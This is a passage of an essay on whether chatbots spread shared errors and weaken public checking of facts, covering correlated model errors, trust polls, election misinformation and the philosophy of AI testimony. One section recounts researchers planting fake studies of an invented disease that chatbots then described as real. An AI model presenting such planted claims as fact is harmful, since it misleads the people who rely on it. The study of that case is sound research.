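Richard Williams considers several ways to check the filter. Designers can test decisions by hand, but only a tiny sample of them. They can compare the filter with expert consensus, but they must know which consensuses to rely on, and experts sometimes agree for practical purposes while keeping their objections. The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed 30 scientific facts that he thinks will last, such as that the Sun is a star. A filter could get all 30 right and still fail on the questions people fight about, which tend to be harder.

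The problem is less circular than this suggests. Goldman's point about eclipses also applies to filters, since designers can score a filter on disputes that were open when it judged them and that later events settled. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) offers another partial solution. It tested 15 language models on pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and an observer can see this without knowing any arithmetic. When two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. It missed the rest because it cannot distinguish a model that accepts only the false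 claim from one that accepts only the true claim.

So designers can find some errors without knowing the truth in advance. But when a mistake is consistent and no later event will expose it, they need someone outside the system who might disagree with it.

A chatbot also differs from a filter in that it can answer the parent's question without removing anyone's podcast. The argument applies to chatbots only if people stop listening to the podcast, or if the people who make it stop doing their own checking.

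### How individual shortcuts could lower a community's standards

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, explains how that could happen. Like Hardwig, Hila accepts deference to experts. For example, a commuter can reasonably cross a bridge without knowing why it stands up, because structural engineers know. In Hila's theory of "collective justification", a community's beliefs are well supported when people reason properly in their own fields and monitor how reliable their sources are in other fields.

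The commuter needs only a correct conclusion, and a reliable chatbot gives her one. But an engineer who accepts the chatbot's conclusion and skips the reasoning has stopped doing the work that made it sensible for the commuter to rely on her. Hila calls this loss of individual understanding a *local* threat. The *global* threat is that the whole community's beliefs become less well supported once enough people do the same. Each threat makes the other worse. If a profession comes to treat unexplained answers as normal, new engineers have less reason to learn the calculations, and there is less careful reasoning for future AI systems to learn from. This could go on for a long time while the answers stayed correct.

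Better chatbots therefore make the problem worse, because people who rarely see a chatbot make mistakes have little reason to stay alert or work anything out themselves. Hila also argued that language models cannot justify their own conclusions, but the point about incentives holds even if they can, because people have even less cause to reason for themselves when a model does it well.

Hila concedes that if the stock of reliable knowledge stagnated, people would have a new incentive to reason for themselves, and institutions might adjust. But someone would first have to notice the stagnation.

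The argument is conceptual and includes no measurement of a profession getting worse. It also depends much more on how specialists such as paediatricians, statisticians and reporters use AI than on how the public does. The parent loses little by asking a chatbot instead of reading a leaflet, since she could not have checked the leaflet either. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites estimates that authors used language models on at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that models may have substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text of peer reviews for several AI conferences. These figures show that specialists use the tools, but not that they have handed over their judgement, because a reviewer may only have wanted help with her English.

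*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Google employees, considers a future in which AI agents gather, assess and publish information with little human input. It warns of "epistemic drift" but never defines it. The phrase seems to mean that what people and AI systems take to be true gradually diverges from the evidence.

The risks they list are more definite. One is deskilling. People could forget how to check claims, and an agent that answers questions before the user has thought of them could also weaken curiosity, the habit of noticing what one does not know. Another risk is that AI systems could produce more material than people can verify, so that people would need AI to check AI. Repetition could also make errors look well supported. An agent might read a fictional story about a company's collapse and report it as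 news. If other agents repeat the report, it will appear to have many sources, though there is no more evidence than before. Marchal and colleagues admit that deskilling may take years to show, and that nobody has yet worked out how to measure a society's epistemic health.

### The same mistake in a newspaper and in every chatbot

In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing the eyes. The team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. Futurism reports that Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real within weeks. *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, an article from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, reports that the studies named "the University of Fellowship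 of the Ring and the Galactic Triad" as their funder. Some peer-reviewed papers still cited the studies, although the funder's name should have made anyone who read it suspicious.

This error was unusually easy to expose because the people who planted it knew it was false. Honest mistakes are harder to expose. Suppose a popular medical summary misplaces a decimal point, so that a measles vaccine side effect that affects one child in 3,000 seems to affect one in 300 (the numbers are invented). In one case a single newspaper repeats the figure, and in the other every major chatbot does.

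The newspaper's readers all see the same sentence. Some of them are paediatricians, and one may be the statistician who worked on the original study. Any of them can object, a rival paper has an incentive to report the error, and a single editor can print a correction. Some editors resist doing so, and many readers will never see the correction. But if the parent reads a second newspaper, she may well find the right figure there, unless both papers took the story from the same news agency.

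If she asks a second chatbot, she gets one in 300 again and feels surer of it. How often two models share an error depends on how accurate each one is and on how far their mistakes overlap. Suppose that one model accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims, another accepts a share *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is then

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

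If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 percent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept 3.7 percent, and if they make all the same mistakes, both will accept 10 percent.

Asking a chatbot from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. With one method, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share was slightly higher across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. In one set of tests, a Google model and a model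 from the company Writer, which had no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong. All these tests used fixed sets of questions or claims, so they don't measure how often chatbots that can search the web make mistakes about vaccines.

It is also less clear who would notice the chatbots' mistake. The statistician knows the right figure, but she has little reason to ask a chatbot about her own study, and the wrong figure is spread across private conversations in different words. Paediatricians would hear it from worried parents and are probably the best hope of catching it, as long as they know the right figure themselves and don't look it up with a chatbot. By then, its source may be forgotten. When a parent repeats the figure to a friend, the friend judges it by how much she trusts the parent. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this "provenance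 laundering", because a claim from a few AI models now draws its credibility from the many different people who repeat it.

Suppose the statistician does find out. She can complain to each company, but she has no published page to point to, and the staff who try her question may get a different answer. If the chatbots retrieve the figure from the medical summary, correcting that one page could fix them all, perhaps faster than a dozen newspapers would print corrections. If the figure is in the trained networks, it is harder to remove. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, leading models are so expensive to train that companies update them only at long intervals, though they can change the hidden instructions quickly. Other websites may also have copied the figure, and the chatbots could pick it up again from them.

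Once a company accepts that its chatbot has made a mistake, it may be able to correct the mistake for more people than an editor could reach. Chatbots are worse at the earlier stages, when someone has to notice the mistake and have a way to object.

### Proposals for keeping mistakes correctable

Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to present their claims in a form that lets people prove them wrong, which they call falsifiability. On request, a system would list its sources, show how it weighed conflicting evidence and state what would overturn its conclusion. A paediatrician who saw that "one in 300" came from the summary could check the original study. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written account of its reasoning often does not match the process that produced the answer, and that people given a long explanation may ignore it, or trust the answer more just because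 it came with an explanation.

They also propose provenance records, which would use cryptographic signatures to show who made a piece of content, with what tools and on whose authority. If fifty web pages all took their figure from one summary, good records could show that they share a single source. But a signature only proves where something came from, so the figure with the misplaced decimal point could still have flawless records. Governments or companies could also use the records for surveillance.

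Their remaining proposals protect human work. Libraries, universities and cultural institutions would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", human-vetted collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge. Public and private funders would support editors, librarians and reporters, and there would be public logs of retractions and major model updates. For the vaccine figure, the sanctuaries and the logs look the most useful. A sanctuary would preserve the correct number, and a log would let the statistician see whether a company had acted, but somebody would still have to look for the mistake.

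Hila relies more on changing how people use chatbots. Users would learn when to reason for themselves, and institutions such as public libraries would promote good habits. Organisations or legislators would restrict harmful uses or require chatbots to encourage understanding.

Richard Williams proposes that many human intermediaries speak to and for different parts of the public and challenge each other openly, with AI as one more fallible source among them. People would test the intermediaries' claims in discussion with their peers, test their peers' views against those claims, and keep revising until the two roughly fit. They could also publicly challenge how the intermediaries behave. Williams prefers this to deleting false claims partly because deletion does not reveal why people found a claim attractive. A reporter who knows the cousin's circle might learn that she distrusts drug companies,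 and could then address that distrust.

### Whether people checked any better before AI

Human gatekeepers have often been wrong together. The three American television networks shared a slanted picture of the world, and doctors shared a mistaken theory of ulcers. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a far worse case from Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved to death. The essay also describes grain grading in nineteenth-century Chicago, where owners of grain elevators could mix good grain into bad until the blend just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to fight a technical system whose unfairness was hard to explain.

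These cases show that shared error is much older than chatbots, and that it would be unfair to compare AI with an ideal press or medical profession. But they also support the worry. The Chicago farmers knew what grain they had sold, and people in the Chinese countryside must often have known that the harvest figures were too high, yet neither group could get the system corrected in time.

AI also makes checking easier. Marchal and colleagues think it could serve as an "epistemic backstop" that flags errors in political debate or helps a patient during a consultation by translating jargon, looking for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions. A parent who would never have opened a statistical appendix could ask a chatbot to find the table and explain it. This answers the worry well for errors like the misplaced decimal point, where a correct source exists and the main obstacle is effort.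 It works less well when the chatbot has learned the same mistake. People also have to think of checking. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish trust, in which someone knowingly accepts a risk, from confidence, in which she expects things to go on as usual. They think routine use of AI text produces confidence, and people who are confident in this sense seldom compare sources.

Richard Williams admits that open argument among humans can also entrench falsehoods. A persuasive minority may talk the majority out of a true belief, or the majority may use the debate to find better excuses for a false one. On the search for excuses, he cites earlier work by Dan Williams about how people win attention and status by supplying them. He also describes a "symmetry problem", which is that bad intermediaries can copy whatever good ones do to win an audience's trust. He does not treat expert consensus as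 a neutral test for telling them apart, and he thinks pretending to have such a test would be worse than not having one.

That is hard to accept for vaccines. He treats "killer vaccine" as a clear example of misinformation and grants that people can recognise obvious cases, so he must think some evidence is good enough to rank one source above another. People have also argued openly about vaccines and autism for decades, and the parent and her cousin still disagree. His proposal would protect their right to reopen the question, but it gives little reason to expect that they will ever agree.

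## The view that AI changes little because distrust has other causes

Some researchers think AI will make little difference to factual disputes. They believe people disagree about facts mainly because they distrust different institutions and want different things to be true, and that a new source of answers changes neither. People argued about whether vaccines cause autism, for example, for more than twenty years before ChatGPT was released. If these researchers are right, writers who expect chatbots to unite people and those who expect chatbots to divide them both overestimate the technology's effect.

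### Why more misinformation need not mean more believers

Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, could greatly increase the amount of misinformation online. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that extra supply matters only if misinformation was scarce before, or if people wanted some that they couldn't find. They saw no evidence of either. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user read very few of them. A small group of very active users consumed most of the misinformation. These users had no special access to it but sought it out, often because they had little trust in institutions or were strong partisans.

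Suppose the cousin belongs to this group. She can already find more websites that agree with her practitioner than she could ever read. If AI produced ten thousand more, she wouldn't have time to read them, and the parent still wouldn't be looking for them.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also compared countries. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online almost everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. This suggests that distrust depends partly on how institutions behave, and that some of it is deserved.

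In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI and elections, Simon and Altay stress how hard it is to persuade large numbers of people, even with a great deal of money. A combined analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Simon and Altay doubt that a chatbot companion would do much better, because there is little evidence that people change their politics to match a romantic partner's, and few people will ever be closer to a chatbot than to their partner.

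Most of this evidence is about votes, though, and factual beliefs are easier to change. Simon and Altay themselves report that fact-checking reliably reduces false beliefs but barely affects how people feel about candidates or intend to vote. A chatbot could therefore change what millions of people believe about a vaccine without affecting an election.

The argument about demand also fits chatbots less well than it fits fake news sites. A false article has to compete for attention and mostly reaches people who want what it offers. A parent who asks a chatbot about measles has already given it her attention, and a wrong answer will misinform her even though she wants a true one.

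In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier largely set chatbots' mistakes aside, saying they saw no clear way for these to spread and become a significant risk to society. In 2025 Simon and Altay argued that friends and relatives also say false things all the time, and that people generally cope by comparing what they hear with what they already know and with other sources. That seems right about isolated mistakes, but it is less reassuring about a mistake that every major chatbot makes.

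The sceptics' argument counts at least as strongly against the hope that chatbots will bring people together. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. It found that people are good at telling true news from false but tend to be too suspicious of true news. Accurate chatbots cannot do much for someone who disbelieves accurate information. Conspiracy theorists already dismiss Wikipedia as politically biased, and Simon and Altay expect them to say the same about chatbots.

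### AI in the 2024 elections

Nearly half the world's population could vote in 2023 and 2024, and some commentators expected AI to wreck the elections. Simon and Altay collected counts from several countries to see whether it had.

- **India:** Researchers examined two million WhatsApp messages. Of the 1,858 that had gone viral, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content, or about 1 percent.
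- **Britain and the EU:** The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) in the British general election. It identified 11 in the EU and French elections combined.
- **Bangladesh:** Deepfakes made up 1.9 percent of the content that professional fact-checkers examined, by one estimate.
- **United States:** About 6 percent of the examples of election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project, an educational charity, involved AI.
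- **Worldwide:** Meta reported that AI had generated less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers found on its platforms during the elections. Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation, put the figure at 1.35 percent of its 1,695 checks, which is about 23 cases.

People who wanted to mislead voters mostly used simpler methods than AI, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph. The best-known deepfake that might have affected an election went viral in Slovakia two days before the 2023 vote. The fake recording seemed to show the pro-European candidate committing electoral fraud, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Nobody knows how many votes it changed. Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia probably explain both the recording's popularity and the election result.

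These counts measure how much of the misinformation came from AI, not how many people saw or believed it. They could also be too low, because fact-checkers may miss a convincing fake. Simon and Altay want much better data, and they complain that researchers are losing access to the platforms' records. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but leaves room for subtler ones.

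The counts cover material that people posted or forwarded but leave out what chatbots told people in private, which is a bigger gap for the question of AI intermediaries. Simon and Altay discuss chatbot answers separately, with far less evidence. They grant that chatbots might crowd out news organisations or give voters a narrower range of views, and that this could be a problem for democracy, but nobody had tested either possibility at the time.

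### Earlier panics about faked pictures

From about 2018, well before ChatGPT, many writers warned that AI-made video would destroy people's shared sense of reality. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argued in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023) that these writers had misunderstood why people trust video.

Habgood-Coote argues that viewers have always relied on the people who make, edit and publish recordings, and on the norms that govern them, whereas the warnings treat a recording as something like eyesight, a way to learn what happened without trusting anybody. He draws on the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who pointed out that doctoring a digital photograph is easy, but that news photographers who do it are punished. If pictures are trustworthy because of norms, deceptive deepfakes are another violation of norms that people were already breaking. They make video somewhat less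 reliable but do not turn it into a different kind of evidence.

He also shows that the panic is old. In 1869, after the photographer William Mumler produced pictures that seemed to show ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could now trust a photograph. Newspapers later altered photographs routinely, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'". Around the same time, journalists were starting to define their profession by reporting facts. News photographers did the same, and "faker" became an insult.

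Habgood-Coote accepts that deepfakes do harm, and he expects the worst harms to fall on women and minorities. Part of his case is out of date because it relied on how crude the fakes of 2022 were, including one of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, whose head sat off-centre on his neck. His argument about norms doesn't depend on this, but it offers only limited reassurance. Some newspapers were still printing faked pictures in the 1920s, so repairing the norms took decades. It also relied on photographers seeing each other's published work and shaming the cheats, and nobody can monitor a chatbot's private answers in that way.

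### Trust that changes with the president

If distrust has other causes, surveys should show trust changing as those causes change. The clearest example is *State of the Facts 2026*, a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. The poll asked 1,036 US adults between July 29 and August 10, 2026, how much they trusted information about the government from various sources. The table gives the percentage who trusted federal agencies at least a moderate amount in this poll and two earlier ones.

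| Poll | President | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Trump | 48 | 35 | 56 |
| July–August 2024 | Biden | 26 | 37 | 72 |
| July–August 2026 | Trump | 49 | 41 | 41 |

Between 2024 and 2026, Republican trust rose by 23 points and Democratic trust fell by 31. The 2026 margins of error were 6.4 points for Republicans and 6.0 for Democrats. If the 2024 margins were similar, chance could explain a change of up to about 9 points, far less than either of these changes.

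In its key findings, AP-NORC describes these figures as "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust, but its chart shows that they include people with only a moderate amount. Without that group, the share fell from 30 to 12 percent among Democrats and rose from 8 to 9 percent among Republicans. So Republicans became less suspicious of federal agencies after Trump's return, but very few came to trust them strongly.

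Other polls show that Americans' trust in government had been low for decades before chatbots existed. Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (2025) reports that 17 percent of Americans trust the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, one of the lowest figures since the question was introduced in 1958. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low, with significant partisan shifts*, researchers have found since the 1960s that trust is higher among members of the president's party. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Public trust in government shifts depending on which party holds power* describes a Gallup finding that this gap helps explain the long decline.

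Each party's trust in government can change quickly when the presidency changes hands. Pew's *Trust in government higher among members of party that controls presidency* shows that the share of Democrats who trusted the government fell from 35 percent in May 2024 to 15 percent in early February 2025, about three weeks after Trump's second inauguration. The share of Republicans rose from 11 to 20 percent. By September 2025, the figures were 9 percent for Democrats and 26 percent for Republicans.

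Trust in the news also divides by party, though who is president can explain less of that division. YouGov (2026) asked 2,102 adult citizens on May 25 and 26 about 48 news outlets. Net trust is the percentage who call an outlet trustworthy minus the percentage who call it untrustworthy. Net trust in CNN was 85 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and net trust in Fox News was higher among Republicans by the same amount. Only ten outlets had positive net trust in both parties, with the Weather Channel far ahead overall. Democrats' net trust in CBS fell by 32 points in a year. A fall that steep at one network probably has more to do with the network than with how people get information in general.

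Trust in scientists has changed more slowly. AP-NORC asked how likely people were to consider information factual if scientists had verified it. The share answering "extremely" or "very" likely was 55 percent in 2019, 63 percent in 2020, 53 percent in 2024 and 49 percent in 2026. Most of the fall came between 2020 and 2024, a period that includes both the later part of the covid pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, so the dates alone don't show how much either contributed. People still trust verification by scientists much more than verification by the media or an AI bot, for which the shares were 17 percent and 9 percent.

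### Other explanations for the reversal

Republicans' and Democrats' trust moved in opposite directions at the same time, which points to a cause that affects the parties in opposite ways, such as a change of president. A technology that affected everyone in the same way should have moved both parties' trust in the same direction. This is a good argument against the idea that AI is steadily eroding everyone's trust, but a weaker one against the idea that AI amplifies partisanship, because a feed or chatbot that told each side what it wanted to hear could also make their trust diverge.

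The president's party does not fully explain distrust either. Trump was president in both 2020 and 2026, but Democrats' trust in federal agencies was 15 points lower in 2026, possibly because the agencies had changed. *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) notes that thousands of federal employees, including many government statisticians, had been fired or had left, and that experts were warning about data quality. If the agencies became less reliable, some of the Democrats' loss of trust was justified, and the Republicans' gain is harder to justify. But many Democrats had already lost trust by February 2025, before official statistics had much time to get worse.

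Distrust of federal vaccine guidance is an exception to the partisan pattern. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders report that about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents have little or no trust in what the federal government says about vaccine recommendations and safety. Axios' *Americans' ratings for key federal agencies plunge* (2025) also describes low ratings for the CDC in both parties.

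The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. The polling company SSRS (2026) asked whether people tend to trust federal statistics and found no significant difference between the parties. But when YouGov (2026) asked about particular statistics early that year, 62 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans said the government underestimates unemployment.

None of these surveys can isolate a cause. Each AP-NORC poll questioned a new sample, so the polls cannot track changes in the same people's trust, and some people may have changed party rather than changed how much they trust. There is also no comparison group of otherwise similar Americans who had the same presidents but no chatbots. The surveys show that trust can change a great deal for reasons that have little to do with AI, but they do not rule out an effect from AI.

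### Newer models, small groups and unasked questions

Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from a time when few people used chatbots for news. Simon and Altay cite surveys in several countries in which 5 percent of respondents had used generative AI to get the latest news in 2024, and 7 percent in 2025. Models have since become far more capable, and people use them more. In AP-NORC's polls, the share of Americans who get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a week rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 22 percent in 2026.

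Even the newer figures probably understate people's contact with AI. When AP-NORC asked where people first go to check news about the midterm elections, 37 percent said an internet search and only 4 percent said a chatbot. But some of the people who search may be reading an AI summary without thinking of it as an AI answer.

A small average effect can also hide large effects within groups. Across all adults, the share with at least moderate trust in federal agencies fell only from 48 to 44 percent between 2024 and 2026, a small change that hid the reversal between the parties. An effect confined to a small group is even harder to detect. If chatbots convinced one adult in fifty that the measles vaccine was dangerous, a poll of 1,036 people would include about 21 of them, well within its margin of error. Nationally, that would be about five million adults, and measles can spread wherever enough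 unvaccinated children live close together. Simon, Altay and Mercier's own finding that a small group consumes most misinformation is a reason to study such groups separately.

Low trust is also a poor guide to whether people can settle a dispute. More than half of Americans have little or no trust in information from federal agencies, but 62 percent have looked something up on a federal website. People may doubt an agency in general and still accept its figure for last month's rainfall. Two people can also give a pollster the same answer about trust and still disagree about a vaccine. The parent might distrust the government's vaccine advice because it changed in November 2025, while her cousin might distrust it because of what it said for years before that.

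Surveys of trust mainly measure acceptance, which is one of the three tests. They give little evidence about whether the answers people accept are accurate, and almost none about whether anyone could correct a mistake.

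## Whether an AI answer can be trusted as a witness or an expert is trusted

Pollsters use the word "trust" for people's attitudes to scientists, federal agencies and chatbots alike. Many philosophers think it cannot mean the same thing in each case. On their view, a parent can trust her paediatrician's word about the measles vaccine, but she can only rely on the same sentence from a chatbot, much as she relies on a thermometer. If they are right, people who take their questions to chatbots instead of doctors may lose that kind of trust, and accurate answers would not replace it.

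### Trust and reliance

Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will do what one expects. Trust involves more than this. Annette Baier, whose 1986 work shaped much of this debate, pointed out that when things go wrong, a device can only disappoint us, whereas a person can also betray our trust. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, gives the example of a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client can rely on him to get her taxes right without trusting him.

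Philosophers disagree about what else trust requires. Ryan and several others, listed in the University of Stuttgart's *Credible LLMs* (2025), think AI systems cannot be trustworthy because they care about nothing and so have no goodwill. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, reports wide agreement that scientists must trust each other, and that such trust is possible only between people whom others can hold accountable. If an opaque AI system took over the work of one of the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example, the rest would depend on something they could not hold accountable.

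Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the usual view that only people can testify. A testifier must intend to convey something, be open to judgement as a rational and responsible speaker, and be the kind of thing that can be trusted. Pritchard adds that a trustworthy informant believes what she says. On this view, an AI system meets none of these conditions, so its answers are not testimony.

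### Belief, intention and responsibility

The belief condition is doubtful even for people. Pritchard discusses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's case of a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job. He thinks pupils who found out would feel betrayed, but he accepts that they can and should rely on what she taught them. So belief seems to matter largely because it usually keeps speakers accurate, and in this case the curriculum kept the teacher accurate instead. Pritchard denies that chatbots believe or understand anything, though he notes that some researchers disagree. But if pupils can learn biology from someone who doesn't believe it, the parent might also learn from a chatbot, even if it has no beliefs.

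Intention doesn't seem essential either. Readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death, although she had no direct intention of telling them anything. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", but she says that a passenger who discovers the voice is automated has no less reason to believe it.

In both cases, though, a person composed the words. When a chatbot tells the parent that serious side effects are rare, perhaps nobody ever had that sentence in mind. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that an AI system generates with no person directly involved and that feel to the hearer much like human testimony. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2021) had already used the term "quasi-testimony". Both terms distinguish these statements from human testimony, but they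 don't help the parent decide how much to believe.

The objection that an AI can't take responsibility for what it says is harder to set aside. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, build on the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory that asserting something means taking on a commitment. The speaker has to accept what follows from her claim, act accordingly, and defend it if someone objects. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to flee hasn't really grasped what she said. A parrot might squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red, but it can't defend the claim. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is like the squawk and gives people no reason to believe anything until a person vouches for it.

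That seems too strong. Brandom grants that a listener can infer from a reliable parrot's squawk that something red is nearby. On the probabilistic account that Moretti used against Hardwig, this makes the squawk evidence, and so are the answers of a usually accurate chatbot. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that a listener who reasons like this has taken responsibility for the parrot herself. Even if she has, a chatbot's answer can still be evidence, though nobody has to respond when she objects to it. The worry about agreement that nobody can check therefore doesn't depend on whether machines have beliefs.

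### The "Epistemia" argument

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make an argument that would apply even if chatbots never made mistakes. They describe text generation as a walk through a network of possible words and claim that nothing in the process separates true continuations from false ones. They compare human and machine judgement at seven stages, from perception to values. At one stage, they argue, a person can notice that she doesn't know something and decline to judge, whereas a model must always produce output.

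They call the result "Epistemia". Plausible wording replaces evaluation, and the reader feels she knows something without having judged it. A search engine gives her several documents to compare, while a chatbot gives her one finished answer.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are overconfident about how models work. Even a system that reasons well can be described as choosing likely next words if it writes one word at a time, so the description doesn't settle how the system chooses them. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements of claims from the models' internal activity, which suggests that models represent something about truth, however imperfectly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also treat a model's "I'm not sure" as an empty phrase. Researchers can test this by checking whether models are wrong more often when they hedge than when they answer flatly.

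The argument about readers is better, but it applies to human experts too. The parent also doesn't judge the claim herself when she believes her paediatrician, which is reasonable as long as someone else has done that work and other experts can check it. A chatbot's summary of a large vaccine study is based on work of this kind, but the chatbot may give her an invented statistic, with no such work behind it, in the same confident prose. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a mock trial in which jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible and more expert.

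### Whether accuracy is enough

The parent mainly wants to know whether the vaccine is safe, so she could reasonably accept a source that usually gets such things right. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, proposes judging language models by their credibility instead of their trustworthiness. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, goes further and argues, building on work by the philosopher Hauswald, that some AI systems may qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities". These are, roughly, sources that a user rightly recognises as much better placed than she is to reach the truth in some field, and as able and prepared to help her. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are.

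Some philosophers think people should let an authority's verdict replace their own reasons entirely. They argue that if the authority is right more often, mixing in one's own judgement will only add errors. Lange thinks this is a bad way to treat AI. Users may assume that a system with a good record already accounts for everything they know, and a doctor who stops reasoning about a scan has nothing to fall back on when the system gives no reasons. He thinks people should instead treat the system's answer as one strong reason among others.

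Suppose a diagnostic system is right 95 percent of the time and a doctor 80 percent (the numbers are invented). Suppose also that their errors are independent and that the two possible diagnoses were equally likely at the start. If they disagree, the odds are 19 to 4 that the system is right, a probability of about 83 percent. The doctor should still lean towards the system's diagnosis, but 83 percent is low enough that she may want another test. If she had discarded her own opinion, she would have remained 95 percent confident in the system's diagnosis and might not have ordered one.

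Lange also lists conditions under which a user should withhold or revisit her deference:

- The question falls outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user knows something that the system probably did not consider, such as a baby's bad reaction to an earlier vaccine.

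This advice is sensible for a system that reads X-rays. It is harder to follow with a general chatbot, which will answer almost anything and gives the parent no clear sign when she asks about a subject on which it is unreliable.

Pritchard thinks high accuracy is not enough to make a source trustworthy. The source must be "safe", meaning that it could not easily be wrong. A parachute that opens 99 percent of the time is still not worth trusting if it nearly jams on every jump. Similarly, a person can be almost certain from the odds that her lottery ticket has lost, but she doesn't know it has until she reads the result, say in a respected newspaper. Pritchard argues that chatbots are reliable but unsafe, because they can invent facts, and even sources, without warning.

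Researchers could at least partly measure safety in this sense by asking a chatbot the same question a thousand times in different words. If it always answered that vaccines do not cause autism, that answer would look quite safe, while the page number it gives for an obscure study might change with every attempt. Because some kinds of question are much safer than others, it seems wrong to call generative AI unsafe across the board. But the parent asks only once and cannot tell which kind of question she has asked. Pritchard allows that she can still gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if she checks its answers.

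### Comparing a chatbot with older sources

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people decide whether to believe familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new problem. Comparing chatbots with three older sources helps show why.

| Source | Did a person mean this particular statement? | How can a reader judge its record? | Who answers for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
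| Thermometer | No | Compare it with another thermometer | The maker, if readings fall outside the stated range |
| Encyclopedia | Yes, the author and usually an editor | Check some entries, or go by its reputation | The publisher, who can correct a page that everyone sees |
| Anonymous tip | Yes, though the person may be lying | Usually she can't, and has to confirm the tip elsewhere | Nobody |
| Chatbot | Often no | Ask questions whose answers she can check | The company, at least in principle |

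A thermometer doesn't need beliefs to be trustworthy, because it does one job and anyone can check how well it does it. A chatbot does thousands of jobs, and *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes research showing that models can perform impressively on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on similar ones. A chatbot's answer reads like an encyclopedia entry, but no editor approved the one on the parent's screen. If the claim is important and unfamiliar, she might do best to treat it as a reporter treats an anonymous tip, as something that may be valuable but that she needs to confirm before using.

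### Goldman's evidence applied to a chatbot

Goldman's five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts are not equally useful for judging chatbots. *Arguments* are much weaker evidence for a chatbot than for a human expert. Consistently offering rebuttals is some sign that a human expert is knowledgeable, but a chatbot can write a fluent rebuttal of almost any claim, even a true one, if asked. Goldman also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that a speaker's manner is an especially poor guide when there is a lucrative market for it. Post-training creates something like that market because it rewards answers that raters like. An argument still helps when it points to something the parent can check, such as a table in a published study.

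*Credentials* are still partly useful for judging a chatbot. People who can pass medical exams can usually do much else in medicine, but a chatbot with uneven abilities might pass and still fail at a related task. Paediatricians could give a good appraisal of a chatbot after testing it on the questions parents really ask.

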